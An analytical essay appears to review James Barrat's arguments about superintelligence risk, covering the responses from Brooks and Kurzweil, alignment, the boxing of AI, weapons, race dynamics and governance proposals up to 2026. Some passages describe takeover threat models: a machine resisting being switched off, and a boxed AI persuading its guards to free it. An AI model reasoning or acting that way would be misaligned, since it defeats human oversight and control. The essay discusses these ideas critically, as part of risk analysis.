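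Part of Brooks's objection doesn't apply to Barrat, who doesn't assume that the machine is malicious. The rest does, because even an indifferent machine has to understand people quite well to stop them from switching it off. Brooks's argument about timing was weaker. He cited a study of 95 predictions of human-level AI, in which experts did no better than anyone else and forecasts clustered 15 to 25 years ahead, and he concluded that "no one knows, they just guess". He then guessed that it would take centuries, but nobody can be confident that human-level AI is far away if nobody can forecast when it will arrive.

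His guess now looks much too slow on at least one point. Chatbots can discuss human motives fluently, and METR found that AI was already speeding up work at a leading AI company. Progress on robot hands has been slower.

Barrat has become less patient with disagreement. When asked on WXXI in 2026 why more people didn't see the danger, he said they were "not smart enough in this very narrow study" and were reading the wrong books.

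### Merging with the machines

Kurzweil thinks people will gradually merge with the technology rather than face a separate race of machines. Tiny robots in the blood would carry oxygen better than red blood cells, implants would speed up thought, and eventually people would move their minds out of their brains and into something more durable. Superintelligence would then be at least partly human. This is a serious objection to Barrat's argument, because a person with an enhanced brain may still love their children, and so have a reason to spare people that a machine built only to play chess lacks.

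Barrat set out this position fairly in *Smithsonian*, though he called Kurzweil "the chief apologist for advanced technologies". He replied that "we humans aren't reliably safe", so superintelligent humans probably wouldn't be either. He said nobody knows how a large boost in intelligence would affect a person's ethics. Humans also have a biological tendency towards aggression, he said, and superintelligence "could very well be an aggression multiplier".

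This shows that merging would not guarantee safety, but Kurzweil needs only to show that it would be safer than the alternative. Barrat's own book supports this comparison, because *The Busy Child* explains that human intelligence evolved where empathy was rewarded and that machine intelligence will not evolve under those conditions.

Barrat had a better answer in the book. Bailey, who described himself as "at heart a technological optimist", thought merging with AI "the most hopeful possible outcome" and reported two of Barrat's objections to it. The first was that many people would refuse to be enhanced. Their refusal alone wouldn't prevent a partly human superintelligence, but it would leave the unenhanced at its mercy. The second was that an independent superintelligence, with goals of its own, would arrive long before anyone had finished upgrading humanity. The second objection doesn't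 depend on guesses about the psychology of enhanced people. Engineers can test a new program in an afternoon, while a brain implant requires surgery and years of trials. So far AI has improved much faster than implants, which supports Barrat's objection.

Bailey said the book had given him "much to think about", but didn't say it had converted him. He returned to the subject in Reason's December 2014 issue, when he reviewed Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. According to Reason's *Ronald Bailey Wonders If Artificial Intelligence Will Destroy Humanity*, Bailey concluded that Bostrom had made a strong case that surviving the intelligence explosion was "the essential task of our age".

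Danaylov was probably thinking of hopes like Kurzweil's when he listed "the positive bias in the singularity community" among the topics of his interview. The phrase seems to mean a habit of expecting technology to turn out well and giving less attention to how it might not. A Turkish interviewer later told Danaylov, in questions he posted on Singularity Weblog, that Kurzweil's camp seemed "unconditionally prone" to view any technological development as positive. Barrat made a similar point when he told Danaylov, in a remark 33rd Square quoted, that anyone analytical about AI would not "just get the rosy picture".

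People who hope that a technology will let them live forever have a motive to believe in it, but writers of alarming books have motives too. One WXXI listener accused Barrat of "shilling for book sales", and he answered that if he wanted to be rich he wouldn't be writing nonfiction. That was a fair reply, but neither side's motives are evidence of what a superintelligent machine would do.

### Good values, or a locked box

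*Smithsonian* asked Barrat what questions remained unanswered, and he said, "Solutions." He thought the obvious solution, giving machines a moral sense, would be hard to program because moral norms vary so much. He said people can't agree on whether they would rather be safe or free, or on when life begins, which makes it hard to tell a machine to protect life.

These disputes are real, but getting a machine to adopt even the values that nearly everyone shares is a more basic problem. The Bayesian Investor Blog examined that problem more closely than Barrat did in his interviews.

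Programmers could tell a machine to output moves that lead to checkmate under the rules of chess. That goal is easy to write in code, and turning the planet into computer hardware might help to achieve it. They could instead tell the machine to ask a human arbiter whether it has won. Ordinary software doesn't understand what a human arbiter is, but a machine clever enough to take over the world presumably would, so it might follow its makers' intentions. However, the makers have to install the goal earlier, while the machine is still too limited to understand it. The reviewer could imagine either outcome, and complained that Barrat, like most people on both sides, had picked the one that suited him.

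Modern chatbots learn what people mean, and what different cultures consider wrong, from enormous amounts of text, so nobody has to write a definition of "human arbiter". The varying norms Barrat pointed to are therefore much less of an obstacle to a machine's understanding, but it may still not reliably act on what it understands. WXXI played a clip in which Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said he did not think anyone had "yet discovered a way to align a super powerful system", although existing methods worked at the current scale.

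Barrat's strongest claim about friendly AI comes from Miller's column. Miller paraphrases him as saying that many researchers assumed they would be able to build it, but that most admitted, when pressed, that this was "wishful thinking". Miller names none of them. Barrat sounded more hopeful in *Smithsonian*, where he said that people who program AI wanted to help with safeguards and gave MIRI's work on friendly AI as an example. The two statements are compatible, because it can be sensible to work on a problem even if it is wishful to assume it will be solved. By 2026 he had lost that hope, and told WXXI that MIRI had spent twenty years on the problem and "they haven't gotten anywhere".

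If nobody can make the machine friendly, its builders could try keeping it off the internet and under guard. None of the full-text interviews from the period covered this, but *The Busy Child* answers it with a story about a prisoner whose guards are mice. The prisoner offers them recipes for cheese, then longer lives, and finally protection from the superintelligence that the cats must be building. The guards need to give in only once for the prisoner to escape. Bailey found this answer convincing.

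The story does assume that the guards listen. A machine that could send nothing out of its box would be much safer but useless to its owners, who would have built it to get something from it, such as a cure for cancer. Every answer they accepted would give it some influence over them.

### The "bug out" houses

Barrat began his answer to Miller's desert-island question with "I don't want to really scare you", then talked about the "bug out" houses of other people in AI. In the exchange Miller printed, Barrat didn't say whether he was making preparations himself.

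The anecdote is weak evidence because it is secondhand and anonymous, and because wealthy people buy remote houses for many reasons, including fear of pandemics or riots and a wish for peace and quiet. The explanation that they could flee there "if it all hits the fan" came from Miller, and it could refer to almost any disaster.

It also fits poorly with the rest of what Barrat said. A house in the country might help someone sit out a long power cut, but it wouldn't protect them from a machine that would take the house apart for its atoms. Barrat told WXXI in 2026 that it was "crazy" for Elon Musk to think he could escape AI by going to Mars, then conceded that he was probably being unfair to Musk. If senior people in AI were buying refuges because they feared their own work, normalcy bias can't explain why they kept quiet about it.

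## Misuse, the race to build AI and what he wanted done

Barrat expected AI to do harm long before any machine was clever enough to take control. In *Smithsonian* magazine he predicted "A.I.-related mistakes and criminal applications" before then. He presented this as the new part of his thinking, but Bill Joy, a computer scientist he named as a predecessor, had already warned in *Wired* in 2000 that small groups could use robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology for mass destruction.

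Barrat called AI a dual-use technology, like nuclear fission. He also told Miller that every technology since fire had brought both promise and peril, which rather weakens the label by making it apply to everything. Fission differs from fire mainly in how much damage it lets a few people do, so his examples needed to show that AI does the same.

### The NSA's data mining

When *Smithsonian* asked what evidence he had for his idea, Barrat first cited the NSA. In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor, had leaked documents showing that the agency was collecting records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. Barrat argued that so much data would be useless without advanced data-mining tools, which he counted as AI. He told Science Book a Day that the agency had used them to violate the constitutional amendments that protect free speech and prohibit unreasonable searches.

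He overstated AI's role. To use the phone records, an analyst started with a suspect's number and looked up every number in contact with it, then every number in contact with those, which a computer can do by following links in a table. The scandal was mostly that the agency had the records at all. A federal appeals court ruled in 2015 that the law did not authorise the collection, but the court did not decide whether the programme was constitutional. Barrat also said that the agency had searched "the entirety of the Internet", including all email, which went well beyond what the leaks showed.

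The example is also poor evidence that machines will take control, because the NSA's software did what its operators wanted. Congress ended the bulk collection of phone records in 2015 by changing the law, but a new law would not restrain a machine that no one could control. The scandal does show that a powerful organisation could use a new tool in secret before the public found out, and Barrat expected such organisations to build the first human-level AI.

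### Weapons that choose their targets

Autonomous weapons are closer to Barrat's main argument, because people hand a decision to a machine when they use them. He summarised both sides for *Smithsonian*. Supporters said that robots would be less emotional than soldiers and aim better. Ron Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, made this case to New Hampshire Public Radio (2016), arguing that a robot could take far more risk to protect a bystander than any sane human would. A soldier who thinks a man is reaching for a gun may shoot first to stay alive, but a robot can wait to find out whether he is.

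Barrat cited the opponents' reply that drones had a "miserable history of killing civilians". But people flew those drones, so their record is at least as much an argument against human judgement. He made a better point when he asked whether a robot's makers, its users or nobody would be responsible if it killed someone.

He also said that 56 nations were developing battlefield robots. He gave no source for the figure, and its origin is unclear. It is plausible if it includes robots that only carry supplies or defuse bombs, but it would be much too high for weapons that kill without supervision, which he went on to describe. Five years later CNAS (2018), a Washington think tank, counted more than 16 countries with armed drones and more than 30 with human-supervised defensive autonomous weapons, such as systems that shoot down missiles.

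Barrat predicted that rich countries would get autonomous weapons first and use them against soldiers from poor ones. In November 2026 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, told the Security Council that wars had become "proving grounds for AI-enabled targeting" and that such capabilities were within reach of non-state armed groups as well as states, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

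Barrat believed that the weapons "eventually will turn against us", but his examples don't establish this. A drone can hit the wrong house by mistake. To attack its owners on purpose, it would need goals of its own, and Barrat relied on Omohundro's drives to explain those. Still, an army of networked weapons would make a takeover easier by giving a superintelligent machine physical force it would otherwise lack.

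### The most lucrative commodity in history

Barrat thought that competition would make AI difficult to slow down. Developers were racing to build "a virtual human brain at the price of a computer", and he asked *Smithsonian*'s readers to imagine thousands of them, each as capable as someone with a PhD, working around the clock on cancer or weapons. A machine that never stopped would work 8,760 hours a year, compared with perhaps 2,000 for a human researcher, and its owner could make copies. If several companies sold such machines, the price would fall, so every developer has a reason to hurry, because the largest profits would probably go to whoever built them first.

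Barrat told *Smithsonian* and Science Book a Day that creating human-level AI was "job number one" for Google, IBM, DARPA and the NSA. This was doubtful for all four in 2013, when Google relied on advertising for its income and the NSA's main job was spying. He called Google's project under Kurzweil, whom the company had hired to work on language, "the Manhattan Project of intelligent machines". He said that IBM's Watson, the *Jeopardy!* champion, belonged to a new class of computers designed to work like a brain, but Watson combined many separate programs that searched text and scored possible answers.

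Barrat, in Miller's paraphrase, said that IBM had been "laudably transparent" about its plans to turn Watson into a medical diagnostician, while Google "isn't talking". The comparison was too generous to IBM, which was advertising a product it hoped to sell to hospitals. A company can be open about what its machine will do for customers without revealing anything about how it might go wrong. Barrat's criticism of Google's silence was fairer, though the company has since begun to publish safety reports on its models.

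Barrat described governments as even more secretive. According to 33rd Square, he thought the NSA and CIA were probably using DARPA to create AI for military purposes without considering an intelligence explosion. In 2026 he told WXXI that he had got this "really wrong", because he had expected the NSA or another part of government to reach AGI before private companies. His reason was that the NSA had a secret budget of $50 billion, but that was roughly the budget of all American intelligence agencies combined, and the NSA's share was nearer $11 billion. However, he had named Google and IBM first in both full-text interviews, so his public warnings were more accurate than the forecast he remembers.

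### Missiles and video games

Barrat compared AI to ballistic missiles rather than video games. Danaylov reported the comparison without giving the reasons for it, but it bears on who should be in charge of AI. A studio can release a game without permission because a bad one mostly wastes its buyers' money. Missiles endanger people who never agreed to the risk, so governments decide who may build them and sometimes negotiate limits with their rivals.

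The comparison with nuclear weapons works less well for enforcement, because satellites can photograph missile silos, but anyone who steals a program can copy it in minutes. Hundreds of millions of people also want AI, while ordinary customers don't want missiles. Nuclear fission is a closer match because it also produces electricity, which people do want. By 2026 Barrat thought even nuclear weapons were too mild a comparison. He told WXXI that people could mostly clean up after an atom bomb in a few generations but could never clean up after AI.

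### What he wanted done

Baum, otherwise a friendly reviewer, called the book "quite weak" on solutions and counted only about half a chapter on what anyone could do. Barrat had more or less admitted this to *Smithsonian*, where he listed solutions as the unanswered question. When Science Book a Day asked him how people might change the conditions that were leading to trouble, he replied only that they needed to recognise AI as a dual-use technology. He made proposals in other interviews, but rarely gave one more than a few sentences.

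Baum saw two options, to design safe AI or to avoid designing dangerous AI. He thought the second was possible because "it's in no one's interest for humanity to get destroyed". He suggested that banning high-frequency trading, in which programs buy and sell shares within fractions of a second, might be a reasonable start. But a developer that wants humanity to survive can still build dangerous AI if it believes that its own machine will be safe or that a rival will build one anyway.

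Barrat's first proposal was to develop a science of superintelligence before superintelligence existed. Danaylov asked him how anyone could study AI before creating it. One way is theory, such as Omohundro's attempt to predict what goals almost any capable machine would pursue. Another is to experiment on weaker machines and look for early signs of trouble. But a theory can be wrong without anyone noticing, and experimenting on weaker machines relies on stronger ones behaving the same way. Both methods also take time, which a hard takeoff would not allow.

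He also wanted "an Asilomar Conference for A.I.". In 1974 a group of leading biologists asked their colleagues to suspend certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed that the precautions for an experiment should match its risk. For riskier experiments they recommended better-sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that couldn't survive outside. The National Institutes of Health, which paid for much of the research, then issued guidelines that its grantees had to follow.

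Barrat credited Asilomar with the benefits of genetically modified crops and said that, as far as anyone knew, there had been no accidents. The precautions may have prevented them, or the experiments may have been less dangerous than people feared, in which case the conference is weaker evidence that such meetings work. Pausing was also easier for the biologists than it would be for AI developers, because most worked at universities, a few funders could enforce the rules, and nobody expected that ignoring the pause would let them sell the most lucrative commodity in history. Barrat recognised the difficulty and told *Smithsonian* that Google and IBM wouldn't want to share their secrets and that the Pentagon wouldn't open its laboratories to China.

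Barrat proposed a body "something like the International Atomic Energy Agency, but in partnership with corporations", where AI makers would share ideas about security. This was a weaker idea than the comparison implies, because the IAEA has inspectors who check that governments have not diverted their declared nuclear material to weapons. A forum for sharing ideas has no such power, and companies could keep their most worrying findings to themselves.

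By his WXXI interview, Barrat also wanted inspectors for AI. He said "we should stop everything" until AI has an equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), and that he would unplug AI if he were king. He also said that a country needs the IAEA's approval to build a nuclear power plant and that the agency's inspectors can look down missile silos. In fact, national regulators license the plants and inspecting silos is not the agency's job, so he was asking for a much stronger body than the IAEA.

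Inspectors would also need something they could detect, as they can with uranium, which is radioactive and takes large plants to enrich. Vadim Kozyulin, a scholar at Russia's Diplomatic Academy, thought an AI counterpart to the IAEA unlikely because the technology's spread is so hard to control, according to Lenta.ru's *Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили* (2026). He is right about finished programs, but training the most advanced models takes huge data centres full of specialised chips, which are much easier to find. Inspectors could therefore probably watch for new dangerous models being trained, even if they could not recall one that had already spread.

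The most technical remedy was Omohundro's "scaffolding". Omohundro (2013), in *The Safe-AI Scaffolding Strategy is a positive way forward*, compared it to building a stone arch. A half-finished arch falls down, so ancient builders laid the stones on a wooden frame and removed it once the arch could stand. Engineers would similarly start with a limited AI they could prove safe, use it to help design a more powerful one and prove that safe too, and so on. If the first machine is safe and every safe machine produces only safe successors, then all of them are safe.

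A proof, however, covers only what is written into it, so proving a system safe requires an exact definition of "safe", and Barrat thought human values too varied and changeable to program. Long chains of proofs are also risky. If each of fifty proofs independently has a 1 percent chance of missing something important, the chance that all fifty are sound is only about 60 percent. The proofs would also need reliable computers, and in Self-Aware Systems' *Formal Methods for AI Safety* (2015) Omohundro called the world's existing infrastructure "woefully buggy, insecure, and sloppy". He still favored proofs in 2023, when he and Tegmark argued in *Provably safe systems* that advanced AI would soon make them feasible and that nothing else could guarantee control of AGI.

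Scaffolding would not stop anyone who skipped the proofs to get ahead. Omohundro knew this, and wrote that society would have to detect harmful systems early, which "suggests the need for pervasive surveillance". He hoped that intelligent systems could look only for specified kinds of danger and provably keep everything else private. Barrat left out this need for surveillance when he described the plan to *Smithsonian*, in an interview where he also condemned the NSA.

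Barrat also called for more scrutiny and transparency in AI development, according to Coast to Coast AM's summary. This fits poorly with the missile comparison, because publishing missile designs does not make missiles safer. Openness about test results and accidents would help outsiders judge the danger, but publishing methods could help competitors catch up and criminals misuse the technology. Barrat did not distinguish between the two kinds of openness in either full-text interview.

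Miller's proposal for a presidential commission was more modest, meant only to "kick-start the national debate". Congress created a commission on AI in 2018, but it focused on national security. In its final report in 2021, it urged the United States to stay ahead of China, which could speed up the race to build AI rather than slow it down.

### From Asilomar to Paris

AI researchers soon held meetings much like the one Barrat wanted, though there is no evidence that he prompted them. The Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with catastrophic risks, brought leading researchers to Puerto Rico in January 2015. An interviewee in Metacast's podcast episode about the conference, *The Scouts*, recalled that academia had until then "completely ignored" the subject. According to StationLM's podcast summary *The Last Invention*, Musk pledged $10 million for safety research. By the end of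 the year he and Altman had helped found OpenAI, which joined the race to build AI.

In January 2017 the institute held a second conference at Asilomar itself. Participants agreed on 23 principles, including one that developers should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety. Altman signed the principles, but the meeting did not lead to a pause, and no funder turned them into rules.

The nearest thing to Barrat's public-private partnership is the Paris Call, which President Emmanuel Macron of France launched on 9 November 2026. Its text, in the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), covers both of Barrat's worries, misuse and loss of control. Developers promise to disclose known risks, build ways to shut their models down and support independent testing "where appropriate". On serious incidents, the signatories go little further than "exploring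 whether a cooperation mechanism would help", which falls far short of inspectors.

Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, counted six countries and ten companies among the first signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, and reported a French safety group's complaint that the text was too weak. The Dutch list has nine countries and nine companies. The United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed, so the agreement did not even formally bind several of the main competitors. President Trump had gathered AI executives in September to sign a separate agreement, which The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) describes as mainly self-regulation.

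At a summit in Barbados on 23 November, Guterres asked governments to go further. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he wanted a global framework with independent oversight within a year. allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) says it would include shared safety measures and common approaches to testing. The prime minister of Barbados, Mia Mottley, wanted buyers to have a "kill switch" that would cut off their access to a company's models in an emergency. Today's commercial services could support this, though it would not stop the model from running elsewhere.

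So far the framework is only a request, and Guterres leaves office at the end of December. Others may keep comparing AI to nuclear weapons after that. In September, a candidate for his job called for AI to be regulated like nuclear weapons, according to AFP's *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons* (2026).
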